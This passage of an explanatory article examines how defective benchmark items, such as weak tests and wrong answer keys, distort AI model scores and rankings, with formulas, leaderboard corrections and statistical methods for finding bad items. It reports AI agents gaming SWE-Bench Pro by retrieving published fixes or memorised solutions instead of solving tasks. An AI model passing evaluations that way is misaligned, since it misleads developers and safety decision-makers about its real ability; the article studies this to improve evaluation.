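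The 5.2% is a minimum, because a weak test is detected only if someone submitted a wrong patch that passes it and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, writes a test that the patch fails. The reviews of SWE-Bench Pro described earlier looked for weak tests directly and found them in 4.1% and 9.4% of tasks. The 15.7% in the last row applies only to tasks already known to have weak tests, so the share of wrong patches among all those that passed SWE-bench Verified would be much lower.

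An earlier study, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), reported a far higher rate. It covered 251 patches that a GPT-4-based agent had written for the full SWE-bench and that had passed every test. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the gold patch. They judged 32 patches incorrect and 37 incomplete, and found that another 9 changed different files or functions from the gold patch, for a total of 31%. Among the agent's 112 accepted patches for SWE-bench Verified, they judged 25 (22%) incorrect or incomplete.

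Reading two patches to compare them is less reliable than finding an input on which they behave differently. A bug can often be fixed in more than one place, so a patch that changes a different file isn't necessarily wrong. One of the study's examples of an incorrect fix also looks doubtful. Django's `OrderedSet` is a collection that keeps its items in order by storing them as the keys of a dictionary. The issue asked for a way to go through the items in reverse. According to Aleithan and colleagues, the gold patch reverses the whole dictionary, and the model's patch wrongly reverses only its keys. But reversing a dictionary in Python means going through its keys in reverse, so the two patches as described do the same thing.

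The study's other examples are more convincing. In one, the developers' fix for another Django bug checked whether a needed component was running, and the model's patch left that check out. Still, 31% is better read as the share of patches that looked suspicious than as a measured rate of false acceptance. Weak tests also explain only part of the paper's best-known result, a fall in the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, because Aleithan and colleagues also removed 82 patches for which the issue or its comments already contained the solution.

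### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers require more of a patch than passing the tests, because they will have to maintain the code. In METR's study, four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed and were included to check whether the tests reject good patches. The maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues.

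Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

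The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem, because it broke other code, or because the code was badly written. Only the first two make the patch functionally wrong, so the half of the passing patches that maintainers rejected weren't all false acceptances. The Decoder reports that many of the rejections came from fundamental functional errors, and METR found that the mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches from it that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed, and maintainers criticized only their quality.

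The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, so they judged whether the code worked mostly by reading it, as Aleithan and colleagues did. The maintainers may therefore have reported some faults that aren't real and missed some that are.

Cognition, which sells the AI coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark that applies maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that open-source maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a patch, and lesser points such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

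Even a blocker can be about design alone. One task was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used `LOG_WARNING()` for the first line and the old printing command for the rest. The user sees the same text either way. The maintainer objected that if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, the first line of a warning will go to one place and the rest to another. A hidden test of the program's output would accept this patch, and that verdict would be correct if the patch were judged only by what the program does now.

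| Reason for rejecting a patch | Does it show a functional error? |
|---|---|
| The reported problem remains | Yes |
| The patch breaks something else | Yes |
| The same bug remains in closely related code | Yes, if a competent developer would have looked there |
| The code is too slow | Only if the task or project sets a limit |
| The model's own new tests would pass on the old, broken code | No, the fix itself may be correct |
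| The patch changes files it had no need to touch | No, unless the change causes a fault |
| The code is hard to read or ignores the project's style | No |

The third row matters more in the latest version of the benchmark, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which gives more weight to "thoroughness". This covers requirements that a developer should infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one part of a program and a parallel part has the same bug, the model should fix both. A test written only for the reported case would accept a solution that leaves the second bug in place. These criteria revive the dispute over what a developer can fairly be expected to infer, because a maintainer who expects too much will reject correct work.

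In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on FrontierCode 2.0, at 45.5%. The score reflects design, scope and style as well as function, so the remaining 54.5% is not a rate of functional errors. Lu and colleagues compared the first version's grader with SWE-Bench Pro's and reported 81% fewer errors. However, their announcement describes this in one place as a drop in false acceptances and in another as a drop in both false acceptances and false rejections, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from catching wrong solutions.

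Merged code can be wrong as well. While preparing version 2.0, Cognition often found edge cases that merged fixes had missed, and in 80% of the tasks its reference solution differs from the project's. In one case, an AI agent auditing a task found a security hole in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. A benchmark that used that code as its reference would have accepted any submission with the same hole.

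## How faulty ground truth changes scores and rankings

Tests that reject correct solutions lower a benchmark score and tests that accept wrong ones raise it, so the two kinds of error can partly cancel out. Knowing that 30% of a benchmark's items are defective therefore isn't enough to work out how wrong its scores are. The effect on rankings depends on whether the errors affect every model equally.

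### A formula for the measured score

Let *a* be a model's true accuracy, the share of items it really answers correctly. Let β be the share of correct responses that the grader rejects, and α the share of wrong responses that it accepts. The measured score *m* counts the correct responses that pass and the wrong ones that pass:

*m* = *a*(1 − β) + (1 − *a*)α

Suppose β is 10% and α is 5%. A model that truly solves 80 items out of 100 passes on 72 of those and on 1 of the other 20, so it scores 73%. A model that truly solves 70 scores 64.5%. The real gap of 10 points has shrunk to 8.5. Rearranging the formula shows why:

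*m* = α + *a*(1 − α − β)

If faulty ground truth causes 5% of every model's wrong answers (α) to be marked correct and 10% of its correct answers (β) to be marked wrong, the measured gap between any two models is 1 − α − β, or 0.85, times the true gap. Even a perfect model can score only 1 − β, or 90%.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) derives a special case for programs that sort things into two categories, where a wrong label reverses how both answers are marked. If each label is correct with probability *q*, then α and β both equal 1 − *q*, and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 2*q* − 1. Labels that are 90% correct turn a 10-point gap into an 8-point gap.

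When the grader's error rates, α and β, are the same for every model, the better model has the higher expected score. The order would reverse only if α + β exceeded 1, in which case swapping the grader's passes and fails would make it more accurate.

Defective items make it more likely that chance will reverse a close ranking. Suppose two models have true solve rates of 82% and 80%, and their mistakes are independent. On 500 sound items, the weaker model scores higher about 21% of the time. If 150 of those items are impossible to pass, only the other 350 can distinguish the models, and the chance of a reversal rises to about 25%.

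Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget for labels, the best way to find the better of two classifiers is to label each item once rather than label fewer items several times. Suppose a team can afford 3,000 labels, each correct 80% of the time. If it labels 1,000 items three times each and takes the majority, 89.6% of the resulting labels are correct, which widens the expected gap between the classifiers' scores by a factor of 1.32. If it labels 3,000 items once each, random noise falls by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which helps more.

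This result applies to rankings. Absolute scores stay just as wrong, because adding items doesn't raise the ceiling on scores. Dorner and Hardt list exceptions, including benchmarks whose new items are expensive and errors that favour the worse classifier. Expert-written questions are expensive even before anyone checks them, so the theorem is a poor argument for skipping the checks on a benchmark like FrontierMath.

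### How a weaker model can come out ahead

A ranking can reverse when models differ in how often they pass defective items. Let *d* be the share of items that are defective, *g* the share of those that a model passes, and *a* its accuracy on the sound items. Then:

*m* = (1 − *d*)*a* + *dg*

Suppose 30% of a benchmark's items are impossible to pass fairly, because their tests require something the prompt doesn't mention. Two models that solve 95% and 90% of the sound items score 66.5% and 63% overall. Now suppose the weaker model has memorised the original solutions to half the defective items. It gains 15 points and scores 78%, 11.5 points ahead of the better model. It would have drawn level by passing about 12% of the defective items.

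Memorising solutions raises a model's score much more on defective items than on sound ones. If the weaker model had memorised the same number of sound items, it would have gained only 1.5 points, since it could already solve 90% of them. On a defective item, the original fix contains the function name or error message that the task leaves out, which a model could not work out through skill alone.

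Errors can also reverse a ranking without memorisation if they are concentrated on items that only the stronger model can solve. Dorner and Hardt work out when this happens. The gap between two models depends only on items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose only the stronger model is right on 12% of the items and only the weaker model is right on 7%, so the true gap is 5 points. Suppose also that the answer key is correct for 70% of the first group and 95% of the second.

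On yes-or-no questions, a wrong key moves a point from one model to the other. The expected gap is (2 × 0.70 − 1) × 12 − (2 × 0.95 − 1) × 7 = −1.5 points, so the weaker model leads. On questions with many possible answers, a wrong key usually causes both models to be marked wrong. The expected gap becomes 0.70 × 12 − 0.95 × 7 = 1.75 points, so the stronger model leads narrowly.

Dorner and Hardt consider it unusual for errors to favour the worse classifier in this way. It may be more common on benchmarks like Humanity's Last Exam, where screening questions against models raised the share of wrong answer keys. When the key is wrong, a stronger model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong for it.

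### Why the last failures are misleading

As models improve, they fail fewer sound items, so defective items make up a larger share of their failures. The table assumes that 10% of items are defective and that no model can pass them.

| Accuracy on sound items | Measured score | Share of failures caused by defects |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 80% | 72% | 36% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 69% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 92% |

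In the third row, the model fails 10 of every 100 items because the items are defective and 4.5 because it made a mistake. A developer who studies those failures to find the model's weaknesses will mostly be looking at defects in the benchmark. The defects also make it hard to tell from the score whether the model has improved. Halving its real error rate, from 5% to 2.5%, would raise its score by 2.25 points, while passing a quarter of the defective items would raise it by 2.5 points.

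Faulty items may have caused most of the remaining failures on SWE-bench Verified when its best score stalled at 80.9%. A model with that score fails about 95 of the 500 items, and OpenAI's audit had found 82 faulty ones. If the model failed all 82, they would account for 86% of its failures. The actual share depends on how many of the 82 it passed and how many of the 362 unaudited items were also faulty.

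### How a model scored 80% on SWE-Bench Pro

According to OpenAI, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. One OpenAI review then found that 200 of the tasks were broken, and another found 249. A model that scored 80.3% passed 587 tasks and failed 144, so even if every task it failed was broken, it must have passed at least 56 broken ones.

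| Review | Broken tasks | Fewest the model can have passed | Passed, if it solved 95% of sound tasks | Passed, if it solved 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, with a researcher's final judgement | 200 | 56 (28%) | 83 (41%) | 109 (55%) |
| Five engineers per task | 249 | 105 (42%) | 129 (52%) | 153 (61%) |

Part of the explanation is that some of the tasks OpenAI counted as broken have tests that let incomplete fixes pass, about 30 in the first review and 69 in the second. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one from NodeBB, a program for running discussion forums. The task is to let people register by invitation without giving an email address, but both tests supply one, so a patch that still required an address could pass. Even if the model passed every one of these tasks, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks in the first review, or 36 in the second, that OpenAI considered unfair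 to correct solutions.

A model can pass an unfair task if it happens to make the choice the tests require. Models trained on a lot of public code may often choose the same names as the original developers, and SWE-Bench Pro's lists of requirements reveal many details of the original fixes.

A model may also have seen the fix in its training data, or may look it up while working on the task. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026) reports that Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, studied 731 transcripts and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved an existing fix in 63% of the tasks it passed. According to GMagazine, when Cursor removed the projects' histories and cut off internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell even more, by 20.7 points.

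Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved fixes for about 400 tasks but lost only about 100 passes when it could no longer do so, which implies that it could have solved most of those tasks anyway. Its score without these lookups is below 77%, the highest possible score if the roughly 170 unfair tasks in OpenAI's first review were truly impossible. Looking up fixes could therefore account for all of the model's original margin above 77%. OpenAI's 80.3% may come from a different model and setup, so the same explanation might not apply to it.

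Finally, some of the flagged tasks may be sound. "Not broken" was never the most common label OpenAI's engineers gave a flagged task, so a large number of false alarms is unlikely. But the engineers and the agents often disagreed about what was wrong, and a task can have a real fault that seldom changes a grade.

No one has published a breakdown of the 587 passes by cause, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% came from better programming, lucky guesses or copied answers. Evaluators can at least remove the opportunity to copy by blocking access to published fixes, as the Center for AI Safety did before producing the scores in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

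### What corrections did to real leaderboards

The largest reported change in rank came from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic word problems. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab used a version in which human annotators had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. Among the models compared, DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score to the second-highest after the questions were revised.

Most of the faults were probably in the grading, not the arithmetic. When the researchers inspected the first 100 questions by hand, about 30 were invalid, and 28 of those had grading faults, such as rejecting a right answer because of its format. Whether a model loses points to such a fault depends on how it writes its answers, so β in the formula was different for each model. On an easy benchmark, where most models are nearly equally accurate, a small difference in β is enough to move a model from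 one end of the table to the other.

Adding stronger tests to SWE-bench had a much milder effect. Yu and colleagues added new tests and repaired the log-reading software, which exposed 345 wrong patches. When they recalculated two leaderboards, positions changed for 18 of 44 systems on SWE-bench Lite and 11 of 45 on SWE-bench Verified. Amazon's coding agent had led SWE-bench Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. It lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

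The ranking changes were smaller than one might expect from the counts. On SWE-bench Lite, no system moved more than three places or lost more than 2.7 points, and the top six stayed in order. Several systems that swapped places had started with identical or nearly identical scores. The weak tests had inflated most systems' scores, and correcting for this lowered them by similar amounts.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent called Auto Benchmark Audit to flag faulty tasks, then recalculated scores without them. Average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The agent rated a fault as major if it made the task unsolvable and minor if a solver with enough expertise could work around it. On SWE-bench Verified, removing every flagged task raised the scores of the top 15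 systems by 11 to 13 points, while removing only those with major faults raised them by 4 to 5 points.

Removing any set of hard tasks would raise scores, so the higher scores don't prove that the flags were right. The flagged tasks were harder to pass. The filtered scores on SWE-bench Verified differ in steps of about a quarter of a percentage point, so roughly 400 tasks must have remained. The leading system scored 79.2% on all the tasks and 90.8% on those that remained, so it passed only about a third of the removed tasks.

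The choice of filter also affected the rankings. The top three systems on SWE-bench Verified kept their places under both filters. But Warp, an agent that had ranked 11th, rose to 4th when all flagged tasks were removed and fell to 15th when only tasks with major faults were removed. Under the broader filter, the systems ranked 4th to 15th were separated by 0.8 points, or at most four tasks, so a few debatable flags could move a system many places.

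ForgeCode and Terminus-KIRA are agent frameworks, software that lets a model run commands and use tools. Both ran Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2, and their results show how much flagged tasks can contribute to a lead.

| | All tasks | Without major faults | Without any flagged tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 81.8% | 84.9% | 88.2% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| ForgeCode's lead | 7.1 points | 1.7 points | −0.2 points |

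ForgeCode's entire lead came from the flagged tasks. The two frameworks performed equally well on tasks with no known fault, which matters to anyone choosing between them. ForgeCode may be better at working out what an unclear instruction means, which is a useful skill. It may also have been tuned to this benchmark's quirks, which wouldn't help elsewhere. These explanations can't be distinguished from the scores alone.

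On FrontierMath, by contrast, scores rose but the ranking of the models stayed similar after Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems. The formula suggests this is because a wrong key for a research-level problem will almost never match a model's wrong answer. α is therefore close to zero, and every model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong. Most of the problems are also private, so any one model is less likely to have memorised the faulty keys.

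### Can rankings be trusted when scores can't?

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *Don't Label Twice*, has argued that benchmarks are mainly useful for ranking models. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt describes the 2010s, when researchers competed to build models that classified photographs. The models' accuracy varied between sets of photographs, even similar ones, but their order largely stayed the same. Researchers later built a set called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different as possible from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

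Hardt doesn't extend this confidence to language models. In the 2010s everyone trained on the same data, but companies now train on much of the internet, and outsiders don't know what a model has seen. Hardt compares a model that has seen more test-like material to a worse student who has crammed for the exam. The proposed remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before testing it. This could make the models more equally familiar with a type of task, but it would not remove one model's memory of a particular fix.

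Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem. Hardt points out that adding weak models to some popular benchmarks of this kind can change the order of the strongest ones. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarises Hardt's view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

The corrected leaderboards fit Hardt's account fairly well. Rankings stayed the same on FrontierMath and mostly stayed the same on SWE-bench Lite, where the errors affected models in similar ways. They changed more on GSM8K and Terminal-Bench 2, where formatting or the agent framework made some systems much more likely than others to pass the faulty items. A 15-point lead on a benchmark with private answers is probably real, but a one-point lead on a public benchmark with known defects is weak evidence that the leading model is better.

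### The bias of checking only the failures

Auditors often start with the items that models fail, because a strong model's failure is an easy-to-find sign that the item may be faulty. This approach can find correct responses that the grader rejected, but it misses wrong responses that the grader accepted, because those count as passes. Auditing only failures therefore tends to raise scores, even when the original scores were too high.

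Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items. Of these, 800 are sound, 100 have tests that reject every solution, and 100 have tests that accept every solution. A model's true accuracy is 70% on each group.

| | Passes | Items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 660 | 1,000 | 66% |
| After removing items that reject every solution | 660 | 900 | 73.3% |
| After removing both kinds of defective item | 560 | 800 | 70% |

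The original score was 4 points too low. Auditing the failures makes it 3.3 points too high, and people now regard the benchmark as cleaned.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had this bias, because it covered only items that o3 did not solve consistently. The study by Yu and colleagues had the opposite bias, because their method can examine an item only after some system has passed it, and it can only take passes away. At the time, about 75% of SWE-bench Lite items and 82% of SWE-bench Verified items had been passed by at least one system. The two projects moved scores in opposite directions mainly because OpenAI examined failures and Yu and colleagues examined passes.

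Wang, Bianchi and colleagues' auditing agent could read records of how models had attempted each task, so they checked whether it was only flagging tasks that models had failed. It also flagged a good number that models had passed. Even so, removing flagged tasks raised the average score on all five leaderboards they recalculated, by up to about 13 points on DABstep, a data analysis benchmark.

An audit based on one model's failures can also favour that model. For example, if ten questions have wrong answer keys, model A might answer six correctly and make the same mistake as the key on the other four. An auditor who checks A's failures corrects the six keys but does not check the other four, because A passed them. A then scores ten out of ten despite getting only six right, while model B is still marked wrong for any of those four it answered correctly. To avoid this bias, auditors need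 to check a random sample of passes as well as failures, and to use responses from several unrelated models.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues warn that someone could inflate a model's score by choosing which flagged tasks to exclude. A company selling a model has a reason to do this. The researchers published the evidence for every flag and did not release a "cleaned" leaderboard. Another safeguard would be to state the rule for excluding tasks before seeing how it affects each model's score.

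### Comparing scores from different versions

Correcting a benchmark changes scores even when the models stay the same. Suppose an older model scored 60% on the first version of a benchmark and a newer one scores 75% on the corrected version. If the older model would score 70% on the corrected version, the real improvement is 5 points, but a chart that mixes the versions shows 15.

Epoch AI therefore keeps version 1 of FrontierMath on a separate page from version 2. Version 2 has 338 problems, 12 of them public and the rest used for scoring. Tier 4 has only 41 private problems left, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. Removing seven of the tier's original 50 problems could noticeably change a model's score even if none of its answers changed.

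How much work a fair comparison takes depends on what the correction altered:

- If only the answer key changed, evaluators can regrade the stored responses at almost no cost.
- If the hidden tests changed, they can run the new tests on the stored patches, provided that someone kept the patches and the software environment.
- If the prompt changed, the model has to try again, because its old response was an attempt at a different task.

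The last case is the most troublesome because companies withdraw old models. Evaluators can still compare an old model with a new one by scoring both on the same unchanged items. This comparison is fair, but it gives a poor estimate of the models' scores on the full benchmark, since the unchanged items may be easier than the rest or cover different subjects.

### When a score informs a safety decision

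OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous software engineering as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, and uses benchmark results in decisions under that framework. It warns that flawed evaluations can distort research priorities and misrepresent safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

A company that wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous needs a reliable measure of its absolute ability, not just its ranking, and defective items distort absolute ability most. In a test of a dangerous skill, false rejections make the model look less capable than it is, so the company may release it with too few safeguards. In a test of safe behaviour, where a pass means that the model acted properly, false acceptances are the greater danger.

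Safety benchmarks may have more defects than most. Auto Benchmark Audit flagged major faults in 42% of tasks in 22 safety and alignment benchmarks, compared with 14% of coding tasks. Some of those flags will be wrong, but many of these benchmarks depend on AI judges or complicated rubrics, which leave more room for error than numerical answers.

METR advises people who forecast AI progress to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence and not as decisive. A decision-maker can also turn the score formula around to see how much a score leaves open:

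*a* = (*m* − α) / (1 − α − β)

Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 70% of a set of dangerous tasks, and a new model scores 66.5%. If the grader never accepts a wrong solution but may reject up to 30% of correct ones, the model's true accuracy could be between 66.5% and 95%. The model is below the threshold only if the grader rejects less than 5% of correct solutions, so the company would have to audit the benchmark before relying on the score.

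## Finding errors from the pattern of model answers

Experts don't have time to recheck every item in a large benchmark, but they can use past evaluations to decide which items to check first. Each evaluation leaves a record of which items a model passed, and suspicious items stand out when records from many models are compared. Strong models may fail an item that weaker ones pass, or they may all give the same answer when the key has a different one. Either pattern can also occur when the item has no error, so a person still has to check it.

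Before its analysis, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, checked every multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly against the original exam. It found two wrong answer keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 such questions. One listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The remaining questions were sound but difficult, or depended on an image or another question that the models hadn't seen.

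### Reading every question that a model misses

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* to build "platinum benchmarks", which are meant to be free enough of errors that a perfect score is possible. They took questions from fifteen older benchmarks on which leading models already did well, and gave each question to several models. If any model's answer differed from the key, the researchers read the question themselves. They corrected the key if only the key was wrong, and removed the question if it was ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

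One arithmetic question described 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies and 28 cookies in total, then asked how many bags there were. The key's answer was 2, which is the number of cookies in each bag. Across the fourteen text benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected the keys of 26. After these changes, models made about half as many errors on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. The remaining errors were the models' own, although many people had assumed that the last few failures on such easy tests were noise.

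The method suits easy benchmarks. If ten models each miss 5% of the questions, their misses can cover at most half of the benchmark, and far less if they tend to miss the same ones. On a benchmark where the best models fail half the time, reviewers would have to read nearly every question, so they need a way to put the most suspicious ones first.

### Questions that favour weaker models

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, derive a ranking from an assumption behind most leaderboards. Reporting one overall score per model makes sense if that score captures everything the benchmark reveals about the model's ability. Truong and colleagues show that, if this is true and a model's answers to different questions are otherwise unrelated, the chance of a correct answer must follow the Rasch model:

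*P*(correct) = σ(θ − *z*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and *z* is the question's difficulty. The model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when the two are equal, and an 88% chance when θ is 2 units higher than *z*.

Under this formula, a more able model is more likely to answer any given question correctly, so models that do well on one question should tend to do well on the others. Truong and colleagues test this prediction with three statistics.

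| Statistic | What it measures | What a negative value means |
|---|---|---|
| Average tetrachoric correlation | How closely success on this question goes with success on each other question, treating pass and fail as the two sides of a cut-off on a continuous scale | Models that pass this question tend to fail the others |
| Item scalability | The question's combined association with all the others, relative to what chance would produce | The question works against the rest of the test |
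| Item-total correlation | How closely success on this question goes with a model's overall score | Models with lower overall scores do better on this question |

Suppose four models have overall scores of 40%, 60%, 80% and 90%. If only the two best models pass a question, its item-total correlation is 0.91. If only the two worst pass it, the correlation is −0.91, and the answer key may well be wrong.

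A sound question can also have a negative value if it tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark and the weaker models happen to be better at that skill. With few models, a negative value may be due to chance.

Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks, using results that a public leaderboard had already collected.

| Benchmark | Content | Models | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
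| GSM8K | School arithmetic word problems | 90 | 997 |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | Multiple-choice exam questions | 79 | 271 |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | Multiple-choice exam questions | 79 | 252 |
| MMLU, professional medicine | Multiple-choice exam questions | 79 | 261 |
| MMLU, five other subjects | Chemistry, econometrics, computer security, abstract algebra, US foreign policy | 79 | 565 |
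| MedQA | Medical board exams | 91 | 998 |
| OpenBookQA | Common-sense questions | 91 | 500 |
| ThaiExam | Thai exams for school students and investment professionals | 40 | 560 |
| AIR-Bench | Harmful requests that a model should handle safely | 41 | 5,693 |

For each benchmark, reviewers examined the 50 questions with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. Two licensed medical professionals checked the medical questions, and a native speaker checked the Thai ones. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 questions had real flaws, a precision of 84%. For comparison, 50 GSM8K questions picked at random would include only four or five that earlier annotators had marked as invalid.

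One fault in ThaiExam came from the software that read the scanned exam papers. It had mistaken the Thai numeral seven for a three, which removed the right answer from a question's options. An AIR-Bench prompt in Australian slang asked for a negative stereotype of a South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, who works in technology. Models that didn't know the slang wrote about actual birds and got better safety scores. The faults in GSM8K included the grading faults that had distorted its ranking.

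None of the three statistics found every invalid question in GSM8K, and each flagged some that the others missed. The method also needs many varied models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to give similar answers and so add little information.

### Item response theory

The Rasch model belongs to item response theory, a set of methods that psychologists use to analyse exams. A common version adds a second number for each question, its discrimination *a*:

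*P*(correct) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

The difficulty is now written *b*. A high *a* means that the chance of success rises steeply around that difficulty, so the question separates models just below it from models just above it. This version still assumes that a strong enough model will almost always match the key. A four-parameter version drops that assumption:

*P*(correct) = *c* + (*d* − *c*) σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

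The floor *c* is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, for example by guessing. The ceiling *d* is the chance that an extremely strong model matches it. For a sound question, *d* should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, strong models' answers will not match it, and *d* will be close to 0.

The table shows the chance of matching the key of a four-option question, with *a* = 2, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.25.

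| Model's ability (θ) | Sound key (*d* = 1) | Wrong key (*d* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 26% | 25% |
| 0 | 63% | 13% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.4% |

The weakest models are guessing, so their answers look the same in both columns. The evidence comes from the strong models.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this into a test for wrong keys. They estimated each model's ability from items that behaved normally. They then fitted the formula to each item twice, with the ceiling fixed at 1 and then at 0, and compared how well each version explained the models' answers. If the version with a ceiling of 0 fits better, more able models are less likely to match the key, and the item goes on a list for review.

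### Land and Bikel's audit

Land and Bikel ran 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three contain factual multiple-choice questions. In the other four, the model picks the best of two or more responses to a request. Developers use these four to test AI judges and reward models, which are models trained to score responses.

The test flagged 874 items. Of the 200 most suspicious, 95% were judged to have a wrong label, excluding items where the choice was subjective. GPT-5.4 made most of these judgments after reading other models' arguments for and against each label, because people could not review about 20,000 items. Land and Bikel checked the most suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes judged a label correct when the choice was subjective. If GPT-5.4 makes the same mistake as the other strong models, it will also judge some correct labels to be wrong.

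The precision figure applies mainly to judgements about which response is better. Only 32 of the 874 flagged items came from the factual benchmarks, and 596 came from RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models prefer style to substance. Its hardest items pair a brief version of a good response with a detailed version of a flawed one. Some of the brief versions are too short to be useful. In one item, the user asked for a program, and the supposedly better response restated the request in a sentence without providing any code.

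Other errors came from older benchmarks. In one GSM8K question, Marin and Nancy each eat 4 apples a day for 30 days. Together they eat 240, but GSM8K's key is 150, as if Nancy ate only one a day. Another team later copied the key when turning GSM8K into a multiple-choice test, and 240 isn't among the options.

A calculus problem that passed through three benchmarks asks how far prey dropped by a hawk travels along its curved path to the ground. The correct answer is 209.1 metres. When the builders of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, converted the problem to a ten-option question, the answer key became 198.7. JudgeBench, which tests AI judges, then took the problem from MMLU-Pro. Judges must choose between responses of 198.7 and 202.7, and JudgeBench marks 198.7 as correct. Anyone who corrects one benchmark should therefore check the others that copied from it.

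A much simpler method did nearly as well. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models rejected the label gave a precision of 91.5% in the top 200. The full method depends on a large panel of models. Its precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

Land and Bikel had to leave out items on which every general-purpose model gave the same answer, because such items can't show how success changes with ability. On 27 of these items, every model disagreed with the label. Land and Bikel inspected the 27 themselves and found that 22 had the wrong label and the other five were matters of taste.

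### Twelve models against the MMLU key

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested a stricter rule on factual questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key.

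The key was wrong for at least 63 of the 69 flagged questions, a precision of at least 91%. Yue and Vance could not settle the other six. The models' shared answer was right for 61 of the 63. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and for the other, experts chose an option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer. Because the models can be wrong even when the key is too, a reliable flag doesn't justify automatically replacing the key with their answer.

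One question is about what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone imports an entertainment system from China. According to the answer key, both fall. The models all answered that net exports fall and GDP doesn't change. They were right, because the purchase adds as much to consumer spending as it subtracts from net exports.

The rule missed most of the errors that were already known. Gema and colleagues had corrected 85 of these keys in MMLU-Redux, their expert review of MMLU, and the twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of them. The rule's recall, the share of real errors it finds, was therefore 40%. If it also caught 40% of the errors that Gema and colleagues missed, its 63 confirmed errors would be 40% of a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. The true total could be higher, because both methods probably find obvious errors more easily.

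### How likely a flagged key is to be wrong

The precision of a flag depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of keys that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong keys for which the models agree on another answer, and *f* the share of right keys for which they do. Then:

chance that a flagged key is wrong = *eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

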